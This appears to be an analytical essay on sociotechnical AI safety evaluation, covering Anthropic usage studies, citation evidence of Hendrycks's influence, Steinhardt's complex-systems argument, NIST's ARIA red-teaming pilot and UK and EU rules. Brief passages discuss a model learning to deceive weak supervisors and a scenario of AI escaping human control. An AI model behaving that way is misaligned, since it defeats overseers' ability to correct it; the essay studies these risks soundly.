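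One recommendation from 2023 became practice. Weidinger and colleagues had warned that a test stops being a good measure once developers aim for a high score on it, and had asked for separate tests to support safety decisions. For Gemini, Google used development evaluations to improve the model, and assurance evaluations, with prompts the model's builders could not see, before deciding on release. This protects against training to the test, but less against pressure from managers, because the same company runs both sets of evaluations.

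In the 2024 report, Weidinger and colleagues also describe an internal council of senior staff that reviewed early models that handled both text and images. The council asked for better tests of bias across combinations of the two, and researchers developed them. This is modest evidence that an organization changed what it measures after a review, though this example, too, concerns the model's outputs.

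### Learning from real use

Anthropic studies deployed systems in its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. This is what DeepMind calls passive monitoring, and Anthropic uses it as early evidence about the economy.

For the January edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) had Claude answer questions about anonymised transcripts from November 2025, including how complex each task was and whether Claude had succeeded. The sample was a million consumer conversations and a million requests from business software, according to iAfrica's *Anthropic Economic Index Finds AI Use Concentrated in Coding*. An earlier estimate was that AI could raise labour productivity by 1.8 per cent a year. Anthropic suggested lowering it to about 1 to 1.2 per cent to account for checking and redoing Claude's work, which an estimate based on capability alone would leave out.

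For the March edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations from 5 to 12 February. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* gives the sample as one million conversations. In three months, the ten most common tasks' share of Claude.ai use had fallen from 24 to 19 per cent, while the share of personal requests had risen from 35 to 42 per cent. Experienced users' success rate was about four percentage points higher than newcomers' on the same kind of task. A model's benefits thus depend partly on who uses it, as the DeepMind researchers had argued.

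The June edition has the best evidence that context matters. Anthropic (2026) replaced week-long samples with continuous sampling and compared how much people delegated in different products. A typical chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of conversation, while a typical session in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, took one human prompt. On a five-point scale of AI autonomy, Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher than chats across all tasks. The gap was still 0.26 points when both products ran on Sonnet, one of Anthropic's models, so the model cannot explain all of it. But some of the gap may arise because people who intend to delegate choose Claude Code.

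Anthropic also linked survey answers from about 9,700 users to samples of their Claude sessions. Most said that they learned more with AI, and those who delegated most reported learning as much as everyone else. This is weak reassurance about the enfeeblement that the 2023 overview warned of, because, as Anthropic acknowledges, people can lose a skill without noticing. The respondents were also not typical workers. About 30 per cent had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4 per cent of American employees, and only 12 per cent were women.

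In November 2026 Anthropic published a study of how researchers use Claude. It covered 207,049 sessions, and data analysis accounted for 33.7 per cent of Claude sessions and 48.1 per cent of Claude Code sessions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*. The scientists surveyed rated generating ideas and gathering data as more important to their results than analysing it. Even accurate usage logs can therefore be a poor guide to what matters most in people's work.

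Large samples reduce random error but do nothing about a classifier's mistakes, which matter most for rare harms. Suppose one conversation in a thousand is harmful, and a classifier catches 90 per cent of these while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the rest. In a million conversations it would flag 900 harmful ones and 9,990 harmless ones. Only

$$\frac{900}{900 + 9{,}990} \approx 8\%$$

of the flags would be correct, and staff who had to read them would soon suffer from the alarm fatigue on the 2022 list. There is a further difficulty when Claude classifies conversations with Claude. Weidinger and colleagues had warned in 2023 that models from one family may share blind spots. Outsiders can analyse the totals that Anthropic publishes, but they cannot reread the private conversations to check the labels.

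These studies examine real use in more depth than the two DeepMind papers do. However, they are mostly about work and contain much less on deception, manipulation or public trust.

### Attribution and timing

A sceptic could object that developers cannot use systemic evaluation to decide whether to release a model, because the effects do not exist until after release. Even then, many models are in use at once and society is changing for other reasons, so nobody can tell which model caused which effects. Weidinger and colleagues concede much of this, citing David Collingridge's dilemma that people can steer a technology most easily when they know least about its effects.

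The laboratories' proposals begin with forecasts and comparisons with older technology. These are available early, but they depend heavily on the analogy and on assumptions about how people will use the system. Pilots and staged releases provide better evidence because they involve the real system, and they also let a company stop before everyone has it. But an effect in a small group may vanish or reverse when everyone uses the system. For example, a job applicant whose AI-written letter is better than the others loses that advantage once every applicant has one.

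For attribution, researchers can compare places that gained access to a system with places that did not. One study in the DeepMind paper did this for activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Suppose activity fell from 100 to 75 where people had access and from 100 to 90 where they had less. The estimated effect of the extra access is

$$(75 - 100) - (90 - 100) = -15$$

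This comparison subtracts the decline that would have happened anyway, provided the two places would otherwise have followed the same trend. The comparison becomes harder to use once rival systems are available everywhere.

In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) instead followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. By August 2026, interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked, and the company was hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff. Comparing employees with themselves controls for lasting differences in talent, but not for other changes at a fast-growing company. The fall in junior hiring is even harder to attribute, because it only coincided with the spread of agents and a company that builds AI is an unusual employer.

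Collingridge's dilemma is a little less severe for software, because a developer can update or withdraw a product after release. Doing so can stop a chatbot from giving bad medical advice, but it may not restore lost jobs or trust.

How much the objection matters depends on who is deciding. A court that wants to hold one company liable needs to know what that company's model did. A government planning for unemployment needs to know the combined effect of all AI systems, and it can act without dividing the blame. A developer, whose needs fall somewhere in between, can treat its model as a contributing factor, use pilots to estimate whether the model makes a harm more likely, and decide before each stage of release what result would make it stop the release.

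## What citations and acknowledgements show about influence

DeepMind's three layers of evaluation are based on the idea that checking a system's parts cannot establish that the whole system is safe. This idea is also central to the 2022 framing. The DeepMind researchers may have taken it from Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, or both groups may have taken it from older safety engineering. Each group's citations and acknowledgements are good evidence of which explanation is right.

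### Two reference lists

Weidinger and colleagues cite several hundred works, none with Hendrycks as first author. They do cite a 2023 survey of AI deception, on which he is the last of five authors, and a paper on persuasion by AI that Woodside wrote with one co-author. Their reference list leaves out most of the names on BIG-bench, a large collaborative benchmark, but a set of test questions is very unlikely to be the source of an argument about system safety. Lisa Anne Hendricks, one of Weidinger's twelve co-authors, is a different person from Hendrycks.

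The DeepMind researchers therefore knew of work by two of the three people behind the 2022 framing, but that work was about deception and persuasion. They don't cite *X-Risk Analysis*, the *Pragmatic AI Safety* posts, the 2021 paper or the 2023 overview.

Hendrycks and Mazeika cite 68 works, and only two of them are also on DeepMind's reference list. One is OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions, which almost everyone in the field was citing. The other is Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World*, though Hendrycks and Mazeika date it to 2016 and DeepMind dates it to 2012. If the DeepMind researchers had used Hendrycks and Mazeika's paper as a guide to safety engineering, they would probably also have cited Perrow, La Porte or Cook, but they cite none of them.

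The acknowledgements also show no contact between the groups. Weidinger and colleagues thank 22 people, none of whom wrote the 2022 texts. Hendrycks and Mazeika thank eleven people, including Woodside, none of whom is among DeepMind's authors or the people they thank.

### An older line of writing about AI

DeepMind's argument has its own sources. Weidinger and colleagues trace sociotechnical research on computers back at least to Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's 1996 paper on bias in computer systems. For the engineering side, they rely mainly on Leveson. In their account, engineers developed component-based safety methods in industries that handled hazardous materials in closed settings, and those methods don't suit settings where software and people interact freely. They also cite Edwin Hutchins, whose 1995 study treats an airliner's cockpit as a single system whose memory for speeds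 depends on both pilots and instruments.

Four more recent works apply this kind of thinking to AI:

- Andrew Selbst and colleagues (2019) argued that researchers who test a model for fairness in isolation can miss unfairness in how people use it. A risk score might be fair on paper, for example, while judges apply it unevenly.
- Deborah Raji and colleagues (2020) set out a process for companies to audit their own AI systems throughout development, borrowing practices from industries such as aerospace.
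- Shalaleh Rismani and colleagues (2023) applied two safety-engineering methods, one of them Leveson's, to systems that turn text into images. Both methods uncovered social and ethical risks, although engineers had not designed them for that purpose.
- Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson (2023), in an editorial in *Science*, objected to leaving AI safety to a narrow group of technical experts.

Leveson's book and the papers by Selbst and Raji predate the 2022 framing, so they cannot have drawn on it. The two works from 2023 are late enough that they could have.

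The DeepMind researchers had contributed to this literature before 2022. William Isaac, the last author of the 2023 paper, co-wrote an article on "sociotechnical foresight" in 2020. Weidinger and several of her co-authors published a long survey of the ethical and social risks of language models in December 2021. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, whom they thank, co-wrote the Selbst paper.

Roel Dobbe, of Delft University of Technology, came even closer to the 2022 framing. His *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, released in early 2022, some months before *X-Risk Analysis*, drew seven lessons for AI from Leveson's work. He argued that design choices about the model alone cannot make an AI system safe, because safety emerges from technical, social and institutional parts together. Neither DeepMind nor Hendrycks and Mazeika cite him. His paper shows how easily someone who applies Leveson's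 work to AI can reach this position without having read *X-Risk Analysis*.

| Work | In *X-Risk Analysis*? | In DeepMind's 2023 paper? |
|---|---|---|
| Leveson, *Engineering a Safer World* | Yes | Yes |
| Perrow, La Porte, Cook and Gall | Yes | No |
| Friedman and Nissenbaum; Hutchins | No | Yes |
| Selbst and colleagues; Raji and colleagues | No | Yes |
| Dobbe | No | No |

A missing citation doesn't prove a lack of influence, because people forget where they found an idea, or cite an older source that seems more authoritative. How much it proves depends on how freely the authors cite. Suppose that, before anyone checked the list, the odds that DeepMind had drawn on the 2022 framing were even. Let $c$ be the chance that the researchers would cite the framing if they had drawn on it, and $d$ the chance that they would cite it anyway, for the sake of completeness. If they don't cite it, the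 probability of influence becomes

$$\frac{1-c}{(1-c)+(1-d)}$$

With $c = 0.8$ and $d = 0.1$, the probability of influence falls from 50 to 18 per cent. If the researchers cite only half of what influences them, so that $c = 0.5$, it falls to 36 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the researchers cite several hundred works, so they are probably closer to the first case. They also name Leveson as a source for the same idea, so the best explanation of the resemblance is that both groups read Leveson.

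### Steinhardt's credit to Hendrycks

The evidence is much better for influence on Jacob Steinhardt, the computer scientist who ran the Berkeley laboratory where Hendrycks did his doctorate. In 2023 Steinhardt argued that deep neural networks are complex systems and that complex systems are hard to control. He wrote that his thinking owed a great deal to Hendrycks, an early proponent of this view, and recommended the 2021 paper, a lecture on accident models from Hendrycks's course and a blog post.

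Steinhardt starts with cases where an obvious remedy backfires. For example, a city builds highways to reduce congestion, but the new roads attract more drivers and congestion gets worse. He attributes this to emergence and feedback, since the parts of a complex system keep adjusting to one another and to whoever is trying to control them.

Steinhardt then argues that the usual engineering virtues of reliability, modularity and redundancy are not enough. His point about redundancy is the most surprising, because Hendrycks recommends redundancy as a principle of safe design. Steinhardt says many parts of a complex system can do the same job, so blocking one may achieve little, just as closing a street moves its traffic to the next one. The two views are compatible. Redundancy helps keep a function running, which is a problem only when someone wants to stop it, such as a developer trying to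 remove a dangerous ability from a model.

Some of Steinhardt's practical advice is new. He warns against training a model under error-prone supervisors and gradually improving the supervision, because the model could learn to fool the weak supervisors and get better at deception as they improve. Low doses of antibiotics similarly let some bacteria survive and evolve resistance. He would start with strong supervision, so that any successful deception would require a large jump from the model's current behaviour. He also recommends not building some systems at all, training models to stop pursuing a goal after a certain point, and deploying more varied models that could check one another.

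One objection is that neurons, unlike drivers or bacteria, have no aims of their own. Steinhardt replies that groups of neurons might acquire something like aims, and that a deployed model is part of a larger system that includes many people, who do have aims. He admits that resistance to change and goals that emerge unexpectedly were not yet common in deep networks.

The sharpest criticism came from a reader who thought the main claim was partly circular, because if "complex" means hard to understand, it is no surprise that complex systems are hard to control. The criticism is only half right. Steinhardt defines complex adaptive systems by their many interacting and adapting parts, but his account of emergence does include the difficulty of reducing the whole to its parts.

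The same reader objected that most of the examples involve a single attempt at control, whereas people who get feedback can try again and do better. Some simple mathematics shows when this works. Let $e_t$ be the gap between the result someone wants and the result after $t$ attempts. The controller believes that each unit of effort closes $\hat{k}$ of the gap, but it really closes $k$. If the controller applies $e_t/\hat{k}$ units of effort each time, then

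$$e_{t+1} = \left(1 - \frac{k}{\hat{k}}\right)e_t$$

If the system responds one and a half times as strongly as expected, the controller overshoots, but the gap halves with each attempt. If it responds three times as strongly as expected, the gap doubles each time. In the highway example $k$ is negative, so every new road makes the problem worse until someone notices and changes the policy.

Repeated correction therefore works if the controller's estimate is roughly right or improves quickly, and if the early mistakes are survivable. The reader's objection is strong for traffic and interest rates but weaker for a system that changes in response to each correction, as Steinhardt thinks a model might under gradually improving supervision. Another commenter was more pessimistic than Steinhardt and doubted that high-quality supervision is possible once a model is much more capable than its supervisors.

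Steinhardt's credit is unusually good evidence of influence because it concerns the complex-systems argument itself. He also cites the 2022 posts, together with Gall, for the advice that a large safe system often grows from a small safe one. Few machine-learning researchers cite Gall, so this citation is consistent with the explicit credit. But Steinhardt was a co-author of the 2021 paper, and Woodside commented on a draft of Steinhardt's argument. The credit shows that the idea spread within a laboratory, from a student to his supervisor. Steinhardt applied it mainly to models and their training, and wrote little about the safety teams, budgets and deadlines of the companies that build them.

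### The posts as required reading

The 2022 posts also reached people through teaching. SERI MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, had a stream on interdisciplinary AI safety under Hendrycks's name. One of its written problems was to summarise two of the posts, with bonus points for disagreement.

In *SERI MATS*, Kay objected that the case for safety culture amounted to "because Leveson said so" and asked for a poll of experts or other data. Kay also suspected that safety culture was an umbrella term, since a safety team's size and budget both affect the culture and depend on it. This is a useful criticism of the 2022 list, which presents culture and resources as separate factors, so someone who measured both and added the results might count the same thing twice.

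For a second problem, Kay had to critique any prominent work on alignment. Kay chose the paper that introduced mesa-optimization and remarked that researchers could also have found the problem it describes through complex-systems theory. This is a small but clear example of influence, because Kay used an idea from the posts to analyse something else. However, Kay was writing for a stream run in Hendrycks's name and had a reason to show an understanding of the reading.

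### X-Risk Sheets in other people's papers

*Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* came out in the same month of 2022 as *X-Risk Analysis*. It included a completed X-Risk Sheet and credited Hendrycks and Mazeika's framework. *Representation Engineering* (2023), on reading and steering a model's internal states, also included a completed sheet. Hendrycks and Mazeika co-wrote both papers, so these sheets show only that they kept using their own form.

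Two other papers share no authors with the 2022 texts. *The Expertise Problem* (November 2022) is about training AI on feedback from people with different expertise. *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (January 2023) is about aligning AI with the aims of individuals, organizations and nations. Both have a completed sheet in an appendix and repeat the form's questions almost word for word, which leaves little doubt about where the form came from. The papers with Hendrycks as an author also keep the instruction to "please analyze" the work, which the outside authors changed to "we analyze".

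*The Expertise Problem* concerns reward modelling, in which a system learns to predict what people will approve of so that developers can train another system on its predictions. In answer to the form's question about possible harm, the researchers admit that better reward models could speed up dangerous capabilities. They add that such models might reduce the expertise needed to train a system, so more people could build one for antisocial purposes. The form thus drew out a harm that depends on who has access to the technique, which an ordinary report of experimental results would have little reason to discuss.

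The sheet in *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* is less convincing. The paper concedes that people could use the framework to direct AI more thoroughly towards bad ends, but argues that the nations likely to do so already understand these ideas. It concludes that the work promotes safety more than it hinders it. That may be right, but the paper gives no evidence about what those nations understand, and the form does not require any. The 2022 examples had the same weakness.

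Hendrycks's group makes the most direct use of the systems argument. According to the sheet in *Representation Engineering*, better tools for understanding models could make people less worried about deceptive AI, which might encourage companies or countries to race harder. The sheet in *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* describes how better forecasts could instead reduce risk by helping leaders avoid conflicts that would speed up the use of AI in weapons. Both effects are plausible, but neither sheet includes an estimate of the effect's size.

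The two outside papers, which both appeared within eight months of the form's publication, are therefore good evidence that it spread, at least for a while. They are weaker evidence that research practice changed, because authors can complete the form after finishing their experiments. A workshop or funder might also ask for a completed form, which would then show their influence more than the author's interest. A researcher changing or abandoning an experiment because of an answer on the form would be better evidence of changed practice.

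### Shared words in later surveys

Later risk surveys use many of the same terms as the 2022 paper, but this overlap does not by itself establish influence. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) has headings for four of the paper's eight speculative hazards: enfeeblement, value lock-in, deception and power-seeking. It covers three more under the similar names of epistemic erosion, autonomous weapons and specification gaming. It has no close equivalent for emergent functionality, although it does have a heading for unpredictability.

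The seven matches out of eight are limited evidence of influence because most of the terms were already in use. Stuart Russell discussed enfeeblement in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, and Hendrycks and Mazeika cite earlier work on why AI agents tend to seek power. The differences reveal more about the survey's sources. The 2022 paper uses the less common phrase "proxy misspecification" for systems that exploit a faulty objective, while the 2025 survey uses "specification gaming", a term already popular at DeepMind. The survey's appendix also includes the "production web", Andrew Critch's scenario in which automated companies gradually escape human control. The survey clearly drew on several groups, and the shared headings cannot show how much came from any one of them.

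*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) illustrates how a phrase can reach a paper through an intermediary. The study surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which participants give judgements in several rounds and can revise them after seeing the group's answers. One of the risks they rated is an AI "race" in which developers or states rush to deploy systems for economic or strategic advantage and become more likely to release unsafe ones. This closely resembles the AI race category in the 2023 overview. But the study's numbered domains match those of *The AI risk repository*, whose compilers combined many earlier classifications. An expert could have rated the risk in 2026 without having heard of Hendrycks, and the compilers could have found the idea in any of several sources.

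Explicit citations need the same care. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* uses the 2021 paper for a definite purpose, to describe a wider scope for safety research. A paper that cites the 2023 overview in its first sentence, to support the statement that AI might be dangerous, would lose nothing if its authors replaced the reference with another. Once a survey becomes the standard reference for such statements, people who have hardly read it will cite it too. In the earlier formula, this means a high value of $d$. With even odds to begin with, a citation raises the probability of real influence to

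$$\frac{c}{c+d}$$

If half of a group of authors were influenced by a paper, and 80 per cent of those authors cite it along with 10 per cent of the others, the probability that a citing author was influenced is 89 per cent. If 60 per cent of the uninfluenced authors cite it, the probability falls to 57 per cent. Uninfluenced authors are probably more likely to cite a famous paper than an obscure one, so a famous paper's thousandth citation may be weaker evidence of influence than an obscure paper's tenth.

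A citation total would also include self-citations by Hendrycks and his colleagues, and would give equal weight to papers that use the systems argument and papers that reject it. To measure the influence of the 2022 framing, a researcher would have to read the citing passages and record whether each one uses the systems argument, borrows the list of risks or mentions the work only in passing.

Even a careful reading of citations and acknowledgements would miss people who use the ideas without citing anything. For example, a manager who took Hendrycks's course might add a question from it to a company's release procedure, and such procedures seldom cite sources.

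## Sociotechnical evaluation in government institutes and official rules

Governments have also adopted the view that AI risk depends on people and organizations as well as models. Their documents can have more effect than a research paper, because companies base their compliance work on official guidance and the European Union can fine companies that break its rules. Officials also tend to define their terms and name the standards they borrow from, so ideas are easier to trace in government documents than in a company's internal procedures.

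### NIST's risk management framework

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary guidance for any organization that builds or uses AI. In a 2020 law, Congress directed NIST, the US standards institute, to write it.

NIST calls AI systems "inherently socio-technical", meaning that society and human behaviour influence them. Risks can come from how people use a system, who operates it, and how it interacts with other AI systems. A risk measured in a laboratory may therefore differ from the risk in real use. NIST also warns that working separately on security, privacy, fairness and other qualities will not make a system trustworthy, because improving one can make another worse.

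The framework has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Mapping means working out who will use a system and what could go wrong, so that managers can decide whether to build it. Under the govern function, senior executives take responsibility for decisions about risk, staff get training, teams report incidents, and company policy encourages a "safety-first mindset". If severe harm is already happening, or a catastrophic risk is present, NIST advises the organization to stop development and deployment until it can manage the risk.

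Much of this overlaps with the systemic factors that Hendrycks and Mazeika listed in 2022. But under NIST's framework, a company mostly assesses its own procedures against its own limits, since NIST doesn't prescribe how much risk to tolerate. A company that accepts a 1 per cent chance of serious failure could follow every step and still release a product that a stricter company would cancel. NIST concedes that using the framework won't by itself change a company's culture or give it the right incentives. When NIST published the framework, it also left for later how to measure whether the framework makes AI systems more trustworthy.

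Most of the sources NIST credits are standards bodies and other official organizations. Adapting a US budget office circular, NIST defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences, and does not use the 2022 formula of hazard, exposure and vulnerability. Its diagram of the AI system life cycle comes from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. It uses the phrase "contributing factors" only in the everyday sense.

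The sociotechnical language also has an earlier source inside NIST. In March 2022, three months before *X-Risk Analysis*, Reva Schwartz and colleagues at NIST published *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, which argued for a sociotechnical approach to bias. The framework refers readers to that document. NIST staff had therefore reached this position through research on discrimination, without the 2022 framing.

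Version 1.0 was still in force in late 2026, and NIST plans a formal review by 2028. The White House's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. A year later, NIST's *Audience* (2023), an excerpt from the framework on the institute's website, still recommended demographically diverse teams.

### ARIA's three levels of testing

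The framework recommends that organizations measure risk but provides few ready-made ways to measure it. NIST began to develop some in May 2024, when it launched ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), which it describes as a programme for "sociotechnical testing and evaluation".

Schwartz, Waters and colleagues (2024), in *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document*, agree with the DeepMind researchers that a system can perform its task well and still cause harm, depending on who sees its output and how they act on it. Simple technical checks miss much of this harm. A filter that blocks the word "death", for example, can't distinguish a question about suicide from one about the death of a star.

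ARIA tests each application at three levels:

- Model testing: a script sends the application fixed prompts to confirm what it can do.
- Red teaming: people try to make the application break its rules.
- Field testing: people use the application for an ordinary task.

Trained annotators then answer the same questions about the dialogues from every level. NIST doesn't tell them which level a dialogue came from, though an obvious attack may reveal the level. Red teamers and field testers also fill in questionnaires, because a transcript can't show whether someone believed an answer or planned to act on it.

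An application can break the rules by releasing prohibited information or by withholding permitted information. This is a good feature of the design, because a chatbot that refused every request would get a perfect score if NIST counted only leaks.

NIST cannot ask members of the public to extract real secrets or weapon designs, so it uses harmless substitutes. In the TV Spoilers task, the application must discuss a series without revealing plot twists, which stand in for private or dangerous information. In Meal Planner, it must respect a user's dietary needs, and failures stand in for personalization problems such as harmful bias. In Pathfinder, it must give accurate travel advice, which tests whether it confidently states falsehoods.

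Pathfinder is the most convincing substitute, because an invented landmark is an actual case of the problem. TV Spoilers is less convincing. Developers train models to refuse help with weapons but seldom train them to withhold a sitcom's ending, so a model could fail the test and still guard dangerous information well. A forgotten nut allergy is an even weaker substitute for racial bias. Schwartz and colleagues say that NIST will have to check, in each series of evaluations, how well the substitutes work.

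In their paper on ARIA, Schwartz and colleagues credit the 2023 DeepMind paper by Weidinger and colleagues for the point that risks can arise from interactions between a system, its users and society. Their 66 references also include the 2019 paper by Selbst and colleagues on fairness, and a study by Rismani and colleagues of whether safety engineering methods suit machine learning. No entry names Hendrycks, but the "et al." in the entry for DecodingTrust covers both Hendrycks and Mazeika. DecodingTrust is a set of tests for language models, which Schwartz and colleagues cite as an example of the fixed benchmarks that ARIA is meant to improve on. Safety engineering thus reached ARIA at least partly through the Rismani and DeepMind papers.

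ARIA's levels fall within two of DeepMind's three layers. Model testing and red teaming both belong to the capability layer, and field testing belongs to the human interaction layer. ARIA may later cover effects on the workforce and other wider risks.

### What the pilot measured

*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organizations submitted seven applications to the pilot. Seven annotators worked through 508 dialogues. In the full results, NIST (2025) counts 185 judgements that an application had broken its rules and 445 that it had not, so 29 per cent of the definite judgements were violations. In another 111 cases the annotator could not tell. A smaller set of calibrated judgements had 49 violations and 218 non-violations, or 18 per cent violations. Neither percentage estimates how often applications fail in ordinary use,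 because the red teamers were trying to make them fail.

NIST combines the annotations and questionnaires into scores from 0 to 10, where a higher number means more risk. It published these example scores for validity and reliability, meaning roughly whether the application did its job properly:

| Application and task | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
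| A, Pathfinder | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| B, TV Spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| C, Meal Planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

The rows can't be compared with one another, since each is a different application doing a different task. Within a row, the overall score is the worst of the three:

$$S = \max(S_{\text{model}}, S_{\text{red}}, S_{\text{field}})$$

Each application did worst at a different level, which seems to strongly support testing at all three. A developer that tested application A only with a script would have given it a quarter of the risk score it got from red teaming.

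The result for application B is fragile, however. Its field score is the average of 3.58 from the annotators and 5.00 from the people who used it. The 5.00 matches the median of five questionnaire scores, which were 0, 1.67, 5, 5 and 5. Their mean is only 3.33. With the mean, the field score would be

$$\frac{3.58 + 3.33}{2} \approx 3.46$$

This is lower than the red-teaming score of 3.55. Red teaming would then be the worst level for B, as it was for A, and B's overall score would drop from 4.29 to 3.55. The choice was not obvious, since the design document's example used a weighted mean at this step.

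The separate scores are more informative than the total. The zero was for whether the application had revealed spoilers, and the three fives were for how helpful, complete and satisfying its answers were. Users apparently found the answers mediocre but free of spoilers. A company would need to know this before deciding what to fix, because tightening the rules against spoilers could make the answers even less helpful. Mark Przybocki, who heads NIST's information access division, also says in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that a single number is often not enough to describe a complex AI system. ARIA is not a certification programme, so an application cannot pass or fail it.

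Application C did worst with the script, before any human tester was involved. But the script included requests for hamburgers and hot dogs suitable for a vegetarian, then for someone with nut allergies, then "the more raw, the better", and later for someone with coeliac disease. Field testers planned whatever meals they liked. The levels therefore differ in what the application had to answer as well as in who was asking. NIST could separate the two by running the field testers' prompts through the script and seeing whether the score changed.

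The pilot was also too small to find rare harms. Suppose that one conversation in a thousand goes seriously wrong. The chance that 508 dialogues include no such conversation is

$$0.999^{508} \approx 0.60$$

With 5,000 dialogues, it would be less than 1 per cent. NIST had suggested in an overview of the programme that field testing might eventually involve several thousand people, which would be enough to catch harms of this frequency, but not those that happen once in a million conversations.

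### After the US institute was reorganized

When NIST launched ARIA, it expected the program to inform the US AI Safety Institute, a body within NIST. The institute's consortium of outside organizations might later help run ARIA-style tests on a large scale, according to Industrial Cyber's *NIST launches ARIA program to assess societal impacts, ensure trustworthy AI systems*. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with more emphasis on national security and American competitiveness.

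CAISI has mostly worked on other kinds of evaluation. According to ExecutiveGov, it sought experts for national security evaluations, red teaming and guidance on secure deployment. CAISI also drafted guidance on automated benchmarks, a kind of test that ARIA's designers considered insufficient. In a request for comments that closed on 31 March 2026, NIST (2026) did ask when such benchmarks are less useful than other methods. CAISI also runs an initiative on standards for AI agents with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, according to slides from April (NIST, 2026).

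ARIA continued elsewhere in NIST. The pilot report came out five months after the reorganization, and on 18 September 2026 NIST published a planning manual for running ARIA-style evaluations. In August it had released a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a four-stage method for organizations to design their own assessments. ("TEVV" stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) Each assessment is a series of events, as in an athletics competition, that produce data about whatever the organization wants to measure. Comments on the draft closed on 6 October 2026, so the method had no final version yet.

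In the pilot, NIST supplied the testers, tasks and annotators itself. The two newer documents help other organizations do this work, so more systems may get a sociotechnical evaluation. But if every organization chooses its own tests, outsiders will find it harder to compare systems, and a company can leave out a test it expects to do badly on.

User studies could end up as an optional part of NIST's planned standard on AI testing. TechNet (2025), which represents technology companies, objected that NIST's outline left most specific methods to an appendix on "technical and sociotechnical approaches", and asked NIST to move adversarial testing into the main text. If NIST agreed and left field testing in the appendix, companies would have more official encouragement to attack their own systems than to study what happens when ordinary people use them. According to NIST, the standard was still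 a draft outline in August 2026.

### Grants and experiments in Britain

Britain's AI Safety Institute offered grants for research on systemic safety. Its call for proposals, *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety*, defined the subject as understanding and reducing the wider risks of deploying AI in society, "beyond the capabilities of individual models". C2D3, a data-science centre at Cambridge University, posted a version of the call, titled *AI Safety Institute*, that emphasises protecting the infrastructure and social systems where AI is introduced.

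The government had an economic reason to fund this research. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, wanted faster adoption of AI and thought this required public trust, according to the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* put the initial budget at £4 million, due to rise to £8.5 million. AISI then chose 20 projects, each with up to £200,000, to study how to protect systems such as financial markets, healthcare and transport, according to its *Strengthening AI resilience*.

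The grants lasted 12 months, so a small team could use one to run an experiment or find weak points in a hospital's procedures. Evaluating systemic impact often requires following the effects of AI on that hospital for several years, which the team could hardly do with such a short grant.

The institute's staff have studied people as well as models. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 participants. People discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, and the researchers measured how far the model shifted their opinions. They also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims that the models made.

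In the study, training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27 per cent more persuasive. Both had more effect than using a larger model or tailoring arguments to the individual. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, a trade-off that testing only persuasion or only accuracy would not have shown. But the study evaluated human interaction, and a change of opinion after one conversation doesn't show how many votes would change in an election, where people also hear from friends, newspapers and rival campaigns.

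In February 2025 the UK government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. It later announced a £5 million Challenge Fund, again with grants of up to £200,000, and presented it as part of the institute's "renewed security focus". Systemic risk remained in the programme in a narrower form. AISI's *We are now the AI Security Institute* describes how failures or misuse of AI in finance, healthcare or energy could cause "systemic disruptions". Judging by these two funds, the theme changed more than the amount of money.

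### Systemic risk in European law

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, defines "systemic risk" as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" that has a significant effect on the EU market. The effect can come from a model's reach, or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This is almost the reverse of the British definition, which covers what goes beyond the capabilities of individual models.

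The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations to train it. The developer must then evaluate the model (including by adversarial testing), assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Training compute is easy to check but is a rough guide to harm. Hackenburg and colleagues found that training for persuasion mattered more than a model's size, so a model below the threshold could be more persuasive than one above it. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, but only if it knows about the model.

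The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its safety and security chapter lists four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The list does not include job losses. The suggested assessment methods include benchmarks, red teaming and studies of how much a model helps people carry out a harmful task.

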